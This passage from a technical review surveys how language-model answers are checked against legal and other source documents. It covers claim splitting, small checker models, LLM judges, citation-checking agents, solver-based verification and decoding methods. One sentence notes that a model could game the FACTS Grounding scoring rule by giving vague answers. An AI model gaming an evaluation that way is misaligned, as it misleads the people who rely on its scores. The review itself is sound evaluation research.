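2. It finds the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or not found. Many checkers use only two labels, supported and unsupported.
4. It combines the labels, for example by rejecting any answer with an unsupported claim.

*MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example that a checker can label correctly only by combining two people's statements. In a television interview, one speaker blamed flight delays on weather and labor problems that airlines could not control. Another agreed about the weather but not about labor. A summary reported that experts disagreed with the airlines about both. Of the four claims in the summary, only the claim that experts disagreed about the weather is wrong.

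Language models split answers into claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 others made sense only in context.

It is less clear that splitting improves the labels. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tend to accept an unsplit compound statement when the evidence supports only part of it. But in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence and the labels for the parts were reliable. Otherwise it could make no difference or do harm. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting helps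 weak checkers more than strong ones, and that trivial claims inflate the score. For example, an answer about a deposit gets credit for "There is a lease" if the splitter extracts that as a claim.

Splitting a legal sentence can also separate a rule from its condition. "The landlord may deduct repair costs if the tenant caused the damage" is true of the lease with the 21-day deadline. Splitting it at "if" would produce "The landlord may deduct repair costs", which is too broad, and "The tenant caused the damage", which the lease doesn't address.

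### Small models trained to check

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Trautmann and colleagues describe the same problem with RefChecker, an Amazon tool that makes the model reread the entire source for every claim.

*MiniCheck* reduces the cost by training a small model for this one task. The model *M* reads a document *D* and a claim *c* and gives a score, which becomes 1 (supported) above a cut-off and 0 (unsupported) below it. If there are several documents, one that supports the claim is enough:

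> supported(*c*) = max over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

Real errors with human labels are scarce, so most of the work went into producing training examples. One of the two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that prove it together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
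4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, then checks that the remaining text no longer proves the fact. This version does not support the claim.

Contracts often split a rule across two sentences in this way. For example, permission to share information with "Representatives" may depend on a separate definition of that word. Examples like this teach the model to look for both of the sentences needed to support a claim.

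The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost, and it did not need to split sentences first. But the formula above assumes that a single document can prove each claim. If the definition of "Representatives" is in a different chunk from the clause that uses it, a checker that reads one chunk at a time will wrongly flag a supported claim. *MiniCheck* notes that a developer could join the documents before checking.

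Newer checkers do better, but by less than one might expect after two and a half years. *MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, labelled by people. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that the top five checkers on 15 November 2026 were "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. The best, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%.

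All the leading systems scored between 59% and 61% on one of the datasets, ExpertQA, which uses questions written by experts. Either the claims in it are very hard to check or the human labels are inconsistent.

GauntletScore splits each claim into parts and queries two cheap decision models about them. If either doesn't confidently rate the claim as supported, GauntletScore also queries a large general-purpose model. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. The system scored 79.51%, level with nimble-v4-max. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0%, while the large model alone, queried once about each whole claim, scored 79.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the extra steps didn't clearly improve accuracy. This result is more credible because Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes GauntletScore, and the result does not favor their product.

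The system records the evidence for each verdict, and a reviewer can inspect that record. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model for a similar purpose, using examples that give short reasoning before a one-word verdict.

The two cheap models agreed in confidently accepting 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. A reviewer with little time could reasonably check those claims last.

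### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a source supports an answer. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared seven prompts for this in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* and found that the wording greatly affected the results. They tested the prompts on 402 responses that people had already labeled, 62 of them as ungrounded. When GPT-4o judged each response as a whole, it wrongly passed 58 of the 62 ungrounded responses. With a prompt that required a structured reply, it wrongly passed only 20, but the share of grounded responses it rejected rose from 1% to 17%.

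Jacovi and colleagues, most of them at Google, needed reliable judges for FACTS Grounding, a test of how well models keep to a supplied document. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The subjects include law, though the questions don't require expert knowledge. One request includes a text about federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded.

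A response counts as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. A model could exploit this rule by giving vague answers, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3" when asked why revenue fell. The judges therefore also fail responses that don't properly address the request.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Companies have since released several stronger models, so the lead may have changed again.

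The scores are less precise than they look, because the judges often disagree with people. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply these error rates:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

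The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores. If they made errors at these rates throughout, a model with perfectly grounded responses would score 78%, so a score of 76% could be close to the maximum. A model with no grounded responses would score 42%. The rates can't apply exactly, since o4-mini scored 29%, though the penalty for evasive answers may explain some of the gap between 29% and 42%. Both judges were also on the leaderboard, ranking second and third in December. Models tend to favor their own output, and using two judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

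Results on legal answers are somewhat better. Trautmann and colleagues tested a range of methods on answers from a legal research tool, after GPT-4o had subtly altered half of them. The best method had a macro-F1 of 0.8 (the average of its F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers), compared with about 0.65 for each FACTS judge. *Fact or Fiction?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, tested five models on generated legal answers and on real output from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It concluded that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can reliably evaluate legal answers, and that Westlaw's tool had improved since earlier tests but still hallucinated repeatedly.

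### Checking claims about court decisions

A judge that gives one verdict on a long response has many chances to miss an error. Demir and Canbaz gave models the easier task of checking one claim at a time. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about decisions that the New York Court of Appeals issued in 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the claims are labeled supported, half contradicted and a quarter not found. Seven models each read the full decision with one claim and chose one of these labels.

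Demir and Canbaz's main safety measure is the false entailment rate, the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly marks as supported. For a true label *y* and a predicted label *ŷ*, where 1 means supported, −1 contradicted and 0 not found:

> false entailment rate = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = −1 or *y* = 0)

They also calculate it separately for contradicted and not-found claims.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed | Not-found claims passed |
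|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average | 91% | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Every model passed not-found claims more often than contradicted ones, probably because it is harder to confirm that a document doesn't address a claim than to find one sentence that conflicts with it. Llama considerably raises the average pass rate for not-found claims, which is 9.9% without it.

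The combined rate makes the models look safer because PARCEL has twice as many contradicted claims as not-found ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined rate, for example, is 10.0%. *MiniCheck* treats contradicted and not-found claims as one class because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. If contradictions are also rare in real legal answers, the not-found rate is the better guide.

Models did worst on claims that mentioned a precedent the court had not cited, with an average accuracy of 72%. Llama got only 24% of them right. Among contradicted claims, models did worst on those that credited the dissent with the majority's view, or the reverse. They got 86% of these right, compared with 97% of claims that changed the conditions of a rule. The words of a misattributed claim may be in the decision, so the model has to keep track of which judge wrote them.

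Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote, since only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. However, a simple majority vote would have been wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), while the best single model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on about 3%.

A language model wrote the test claims and their errors, so real mistakes may be harder or easier to detect. That model was apparently Gemini 3 Flash, which also selected the example claims from real briefs and may therefore have had an advantage.

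### Is "not found" always the right label?

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One claim describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision states only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Models often marked the claim as supported because they had learned in training what that section covers. Demir and Canbaz accept that the claim is legally accurate, but they count this as an error in which parametric knowledge overrode the text.

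"Not found" is correct if the decision is the only source, because someone who doesn't know section 600 cannot confirm the claim by reading it. But a New York traffic lawyer would probably accept the description at once, and lawyers write such notes for each other. The label therefore depends on who the "generic hearer" is, to use Rashkin and colleagues' term.

A better checker would follow the reference, read section 600 and report that the decision and the statute together support the claim. A checker that relied on memory would also label the claim "supported" here, but if the legislature had rewritten the section, it might miss a change that opening the right version would reveal.

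The example also shows that some of the 15.4% are mild errors. A checker does a lawyer much more harm by accepting a precedent that the court never cited than by accepting a correct description of a statute. Demir and Canbaz do not report how many errors were of each kind.

### How many warnings would be right?

PARCEL has a much higher proportion of bad claims than a good research tool would produce. This matters because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most claims are good. On average, the seven models flagged 2.2% of supported claims and passed 15.4% of not-found claims.

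Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are supported and 50 are not found. The checker catches 50 × 0.846, or about 42, of the claims that are not found and misses 8. It also flags 950 × 0.022, or about 21, of the supported ones, so about a third of its 63 warnings are false. Among the 937 claims it accepts, fewer than 1% are unsupported, compared with 5% before checking.

The table also shows the results if only 10 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, and compares PARCEL's models with the two cheap decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used. The decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, but they were tested on different material that was less focused on law.

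| Checker | Bad claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good claims flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARCEL average | 50 | 42 | 8 | 21 | 67% |
| PARCEL average | 10 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 28% |
| Cheap decision models | 50 | 34 | 16 | 105 | 24% |
| Cheap decision models | 10 | 7 | 3 | 109 | 6% |

As the research tool improves, a larger share of the warnings are false. A lawyer who finds that 94 of every 100 warnings are false will soon ignore them all, including the six that are correct. Hobbs and Hinson make a similar point, and for that reason their system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. As a result, it catches fewer unsupported claims than its strictest model does alone.

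The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the software is used. A firm about to file a brief might accept 20 false alarms to catch one bad claim, because each takes only a few minutes to resolve. A chatbot that withholds every flagged answer from tenants would need a much lower rate.

### Checking the citations in a brief

PARCEL gives the model the right decision, but someone checking a brief has to find each cited case first. Liu and colleagues, who also measured invented citations across generations of ChatGPT, tested this with LePhantomCite, a June 2026 benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. One thousand come from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are statements from *Large Legal Fictions* that Liu and colleagues had checked by hand, and most of them are wrong.

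Liu and colleagues tested five models as search agents on 390 of the excerpts. Each agent had up to 30 steps to look up citations in CourtListener, open and search the opinions, and search the web. It kept a running list of the citations, quotations and statements in the excerpt, and marked each one correct, hallucinated or pending. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

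With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, the highest recall in the test, compared with 58.2% without them. But its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were right. GPT-5 would be the better choice for catching as many errors as possible, but Claude Code would suit someone with little time for false alarms.

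The table shows the share of each type of error that the two agents found.

| Error type | What is wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect page reference | The case is right but the page is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 95.2% | 71.7% |
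| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both agents were good at finding invented cases, the errors that have embarrassed lawyers most. They were less reliable at finding misrepresentations, which required reading the opinion. GPT-5 still missed about one in six.

The precision figures would probably be lower for real briefs, since most contain far fewer errors than these excerpts. Whole briefs are also much longer. A typical excerpt cites only two cases, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even on these short excerpts, GPT-5 used up its 30 steps 29.5% of the time, often by repeating a search that had failed.

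Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real mistakes by the lawyers. In one brief, GPT-5 found "Plyer v. Doe" instead of "Plyler v. Doe", and in another "587 U.S. 460" instead of "567 U.S. 460". Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key to count these as errors. Such mistakes seldom change a case, but a lawyer would want to fix them before filing.

### Missing pages and missing cases

The agents did poorly on page references because their copies of the opinions sometimes lacked page numbers. Liu and colleagues created these errors by replacing the page number with an earlier one from the same opinion, which an agent can detect only if its copy shows where each page begins. That information often comes from commercial publishers, and free copies may omit it. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model could not work out the page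 from such a copy, though it might find another document that quotes the passage with its page number.

Free databases also lack some cases, and others are hard to find because lawyers cite them by a number that only Westlaw or Lexis uses. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. An agent that treats a failed lookup as proof that a case is invented will wrongly accuse lawyers of inventing cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

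GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it searched the web when it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number. It found the same citation in a document from a federal court, so it marked the case as real. This method is sensible, but it will become less reliable if invented citations spread from filing to filing.

Claude Code usually searched for the case by its content instead of its number, so it could confirm what the case decided but not that the number was correct. This may be one reason it missed more mismatches between names and references.

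Liu and colleagues conclude that better access to legal data would improve automatic checking regardless of the model. People without a lawyer would benefit most, since they seldom have subscriptions to Westlaw or Lexis. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence that a case does not exist than a failed search on CourtListener. CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law.

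### Turning rules into logic

All these checkers rely on a model's judgment, which can vary with the wording or order of the rules. Another approach translates the rules into formal logic and uses a solver, a program that determines whether any situation satisfies a set of logical formulas. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model to translate company policies into SMT-LIB, a standard language for such formulas, so that the solver Z3 can check a chatbot's replies. Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, for policy documents. Researchers have also applied this approach to tax statutes, using a model to translate the law and the taxpayer's facts and a solver to work out the result.

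To check a claim, the solver looks for a situation that fits the rules and facts but makes the claim false. If there is none, the claim must be true whenever the rules and facts are. It then looks for a situation in which the claim is true. The two results together give the three labels:

| Can the claim be false? | Can the claim be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Supported |
| Yes | No | Contradicted |
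| Yes | Yes | Not found |
| No | No | None, because the rules or facts conflict |

One example is the claim that the landlord in the lease must pay interest on the deposit. No rule in the lease mentions interest, so the solver finds one situation in which the landlord owes it and another in which he does not, and the claim is labeled "not found". This label is the hardest for language models to assign, but a solver assigns it as easily as the others.

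*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses a kind of logic program in which a rule applies unless an exception defeats it, which suits statutes. In the invented Deposits Act, the 14-day deadline in section 14 would apply by default, and section 31 would switch it off for people who live in the owner's home. On objective policies, this method did significantly better than a model reasoning in ordinary language and used far fewer tokens. On subjective policies it helped little, because the model made errors in extracting the facts. A program can compare two dates, but someone still has to decide whether a repair cost was "reasonable" before the logic can use it.

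### What a proof guarantees

If the solver works correctly, its verdict follows with certainty from the formulas. But the proof does not show that the formulas mean the same as the document, and small choices in translating the document into formulas can reverse the verdict.

Take the lease's 21-day deadline. Let *k* be the day the tenant returns the keys and *r* the day the deposit comes back. A natural translation is:

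> *r* ≤ *k* + 21

Now suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that the landlord has 30 days. The same style of translation gives *r* ≤ *k* + 30. Any deposit returned within 21 days is also returned within 30, so the solver finds the claim supported. The proof is valid, but the tenant has the wrong deadline. Another reasonable-looking translation treats the deadline as a quantity *d*. The lease then gives *d* = *k* + 21 and the chatbot's answer gives *d* = *k* + 30, so the solver finds a contradiction.

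A translation can also leave something out. If it includes section 14 of the Deposits Act but not section 31, the solver will prove that the lodger must get the deposit back within 14 days. This is the same mistake as the retrieval error, but the proof makes it look more reliable.

Adding proofs doesn't remove this gap. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a policy, writes a precise specification of its rules, and then writes a program that checks compliance, with a proof in the proof checker Lean that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out bugs in the program, and a failed proof can reveal a specification that nothing could satisfy. But if the model misunderstood the policy, the program will enforce the wrong rules. *Stratified Consistency Distillation* has a similar weakness. It creates training examples from a larger model's translations without human labels, so the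 small model may learn the larger one's mistakes.

A lawyer can reduce the risk by reviewing the translated rules once, before the system answers any questions. This is practical for a ten-page leave policy but much harder for a tax code. The review also covers only the rules, and each new question and answer needs its own translation, usually with no lawyer to check it. If the system fails to record that the lodger lives in the landlord's house, it will give the wrong deadline even if its translation of the Deposits Act is perfect.

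## Can a model be made to keep to the text, or to say that the text is silent?

A checker can catch a bad answer only after a model has written it. Developers can also try to prevent such answers by changing how the model selects words or by training it to rely less on memory. If a contract requires 45 days' notice and most similar contracts require 30, the model should answer "45 days". If the contract has no notice clause, the answer should state that.

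The simplest method is to tell the model to use only the document. With that instruction, the five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed a one-sentence document almost every time. A more complex method is worth using only if it works better than the instruction, and not every study includes that comparison.

### Amplifying the document

Context-aware decoding changes a model's predictions without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each word, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. They then favor the words that the document made more likely. For a question *x*, a document *c* and the answer so far *y*:

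> new score = p(word | *c*, *x*, *y*) · [p(word | *c*, *x*, *y*) / p(word | *x*, *y*)]^α

Dividing each score by the total turns the scores back into probabilities. The same rule is often written with logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities with the softmax function:

> softmax[(1 + α) · logit(word | *c*, *x*, *y*) − α · logit(word | *x*, *y*)]

The constant α sets the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Here is the notice period with invented probabilities and α = 1:

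| | "30" | "45" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the contract | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with the contract | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New score | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 |
| New probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Ordinary decoding would favor "30", but the adjusted model favors "45". With α = 0.5, "45" would still win, with a probability of 62%.

The formula amplifies every change that the document causes, even an irrelevant one. Suppose the contract has no notice clause but gives customers 45 days to pay an invoice. The payment term may still make "45" more likely as an answer about notice, and the method would then strengthen a wrong answer. The formula can also promote very unlikely words. A third word with a probability of 1% with the contract and 0.01% without it would have a new score of 1.0, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of appearing.

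Shi and colleagues tested eight models on passages in which a random name had replaced the right answer. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. FLAN-T5 11B, which had instruction training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. The method lowered its accuracy on unaltered passages from 85.5% to 82.5%, perhaps because it had already trained on those questions. Current models also have instruction training, so their gains would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's.

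### Tests on legal text

*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) tested context-aware decoding on five legal datasets and compared it with its own method, which copies words from the source. It used two open models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and the legal model Saul. The table gives Mistral's faithfulness scores. Faithfulness is a software estimate, out of 100, of how well the supplied passages support the answer.

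| Task | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting terms from contracts | 76.3 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Questions on Australian legal documents | 59.9 | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Questions on Abu Dhabi financial regulations | 90.8 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Questions on European human rights judgments | 89.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| Continuing the analysis in US court documents | 74.0 | 66.4 | 79.5 |

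Context-aware decoding helped with short answers from contracts but mostly hurt longer ones, probably because a long answer gives the method more chances to promote an odd word, which then affects everything after it. AdaCAD, a variant that lowers α when the predictions with and without the document agree, did about the same.

CoCoLex stores the model's internal state at each word of the passages, together with the word that came next. As the model writes, the software finds the stored states most like the current one and favors the words that followed them. It then mixes these copying probabilities with the model's own:

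> p(word) = λ · p_model(word) + (1 − λ) · p_copy(word), where λ = exp(−*H* / ln |*V*|)

*H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, so the method copies more in those cases. But if the model gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "45" a probability of 0.4, and its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, λ is about 0.94. Even if the copying part puts all its probability on "45", the probability of "45" rises only from 40% to 44%. (The method also averages λ over recent words, which this example ignores.) CoCoLex should therefore help least when the model gives a high probability to a wrong term from its training.

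A legal expert rated answers to 25 of the human rights questions for faithfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5. CoCoLex averaged 4.44, ordinary decoding 4.24 and AdaCAD 3.84. The expert's ranking matches the software's, but the sample is small. The models also received passages from documents already known to be relevant, so search errors had less effect.

Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, and CoCoLex also needs its internal states, so they suit open models best. Context-aware decoding took about 1.7 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, and CoCoLex took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long. Researchers are still revising context-aware decoding. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep the method from making answers worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another way to contrast predictions.

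### Training on swapped facts

A developer can also train a model on passages that contradict its memory, so that only answers from the passage earn a reward. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents 99,094 such examples, built from two public sets of questions. Software finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one example, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois" instead of Chicago.

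Ju and colleagues have not trained or tested a model on the data, so its effect on a model is unknown. Their automatic checks passed all 200 sampled examples, but these came from only one of the two sources. An example they print from the other source looks faulty. The new answer to the question of which island group uses the rufiyaa is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still names the Maldives. Training on such an example would teach a model to contradict its text.

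About a fifth of the examples swap a date or a number, which is useful practice for notice periods and deadlines. None of them trains a model to notice an exception. Every passage contains an answer, so the examples don't train a model to say that the text is silent either.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives a better idea of what training can achieve. It compares several methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using general-knowledge questions whose passages contradict what the models learned. The table shows how often the models' answers exactly matched those in the passages. CANOE rewards a model for keeping to the passage, and ProbeRAG is the paper's own method. The ConFiQA columns cover that benchmark's single-fact questions.

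| Method | Llama 3.1, ConFiQA | Qwen3, ConFiQA | Mistral, ConFiQA | Llama 3.1, SQuAD | Qwen3, SQuAD | Mistral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 49.0% | 64.2% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Instruction | 67.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 47.7% | 46.1% | 37.4% |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1% | 62.0% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| CANOE | 77.7% | 86.5% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 53.4% | 42.5% |
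| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.6% |

ProbeRAG scored 24 to 28 points higher than the instruction on ConFiQA, but only 6 to 16 points higher on SQuAD. The trained methods had learned from other ConFiQA questions, so the SQuAD gains are a better guide to how they would do on unfamiliar documents. Context-aware decoding did worse than giving the model the passage alone in all six comparisons.

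The instruction in this test also presents the passage as someone's opinion, so it is a little less plain than the request a lawyer would type. On a third benchmark, FaithEval, the instruction reduced Llama's exact matches from 53.1% to 15.1%. A better-worded instruction might have narrowed ProbeRAG's lead.

### Detecting conflicts inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. ProbeRAG uses one to detect when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training:

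1. GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and software keeps those most similar to the question.
2. The probe labels each remaining statement as agreeing or conflicting with the model's knowledge.
3. Software puts tags around the conflicting statements, and extra training makes the model pay more attention to tagged text.

The probes were right 80% to 89% of the time on the three benchmarks. A lawyer might find their warnings useful even without the third step, because a clause that conflicts with a model's memory may be unusual.

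The first step is risky for legal text, because a similarity filter could discard an exception, such as section 31 of the invented Deposits Act, before it reaches the probe. The three parts also seem to depend on each other. On FaithEval, Llama scored 74.4 for word overlap with the right answer when it used all three, but about 62 when any one was removed, which is below the 66.9 it scored with the passage alone.

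Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, control memory more directly. They add an adjustable gate to each of the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold most learned facts. For an internal state *h*, with normalization omitted:

> new state = *h* + *g* · FFN(*h*), where *g* = 2 · σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so the gate *g* lies between 0 and 2. A gate below 1 weakens the layer's contribution, and a gate above 1 strengthens it. Each gate starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts only *w* and *b*, rewarding answers that match the reference answer.

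On six general question-answering datasets, SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average word-overlap score from 56.0 with an ordinary RAG prompt to 67.0. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose only from 75.1 to 75.9. Li and colleagues did not separately test an instruction to use only the passages, so SPARK's gain over such an instruction is unknown and could easily be zero for the larger model.

SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's exact matches on ConFiQA's single-fact questions from 27.2% to 28.6%. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, the same model scored 64.2% on these questions with no special method. Differences in prompts or scoring between the two papers evidently affect the score far more than SPARK does here.

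SPARK can favor the model's memory over the document. Li and colleagues let the gates strengthen memory because retrieved passages can be unreliable. This makes sense for web search but is dangerous for a contract with unusual terms.

### Can the retrieved text answer the question?

None of these methods lets the model reliably recognize when a document doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate judgment that software can make before the model answers. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because it could mean Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

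Judging whether a text contains enough information to answer a question does not require knowing the right answer in advance. On 115 examples that people had labeled, Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgment correctly 93% of the time.

Joren and colleagues then used this judge to study how models of 2024 answered general-knowledge questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with retrieved text. Part of that drop is welcome, since the text answered many of the questions. But models also answered more often when the text did not help. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

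Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, from memory, by inference or by luck. They therefore decided against having a system refuse all such questions. Instead, they predicted which answers would be wrong by combining the model's own confidence with a label for whether the context was sufficient, and withheld answers whose predicted risk of error was above a chosen level. In the better cases, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%, but it did not help Gemma on one of the datasets.

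For a question about what a lease provides, the stricter rule seems better, because a system that follows it withholds only guesses that the lease doesn't support. When it refuses, the system should say that the passages it found do not settle the question, because it may not have read the whole lease.

Even a perfect sufficiency judge would not protect the lodger from a wrong answer, because the definition deliberately allows sufficient context to support one. Section 14 supports a plausible answer, "14 days", so it counts as sufficient even without section 31. Long texts add a practical problem, because in the version that withholds answers, a small model judges 1,600 tokens at a time, and one sufficient chunk is enough for the whole text to pass. A rule in one chunk could therefore pass while its exception is in another.

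Joren and colleagues also tried training models to say "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers but still hallucinated more often than they abstained. One Mistral model abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

Google now uses a judgment of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to decide whether to keep searching. In Rashtchian and Juan (2026), *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, one agent compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing, and starts another search. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the next one looks for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 general questions correctly, though it had to choose among four document collections. The test did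 not measure how the system behaves when no document has the answer. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant text that makes answers worse, so extra searching can also do harm.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

Conformal methods keep the safest part of an answer instead of refusing all of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply them to language models. For answers about documents, the procedure would work as follows:

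1. People label the claims in a set of *n* calibration answers as supported or unsupported.
2. Software gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For each calibration answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are supported.
4. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate that the developer will accept.
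5. It removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

With 99 calibration answers and ε = 10%, the software uses the 90th cut-off. Suppose that is 0.8. In an answer about a deposit, the claim about the 21-day deadline might score 0.95 and stay, while the claim about interest scores 0.4 and goes. The method guarantees that:

> P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − ε

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) gives a formal test that a claim passes if the accepted facts together imply it. A contract claim that depends on both a clause and a definition could therefore count as supported.

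The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A tool calibrated on leases could lose the guarantee when people start asking about merger agreements. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If 90% of questions concern leases and the tool succeeds on 95% of them, it can succeed on 45% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge both limits and add that the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a worse result.

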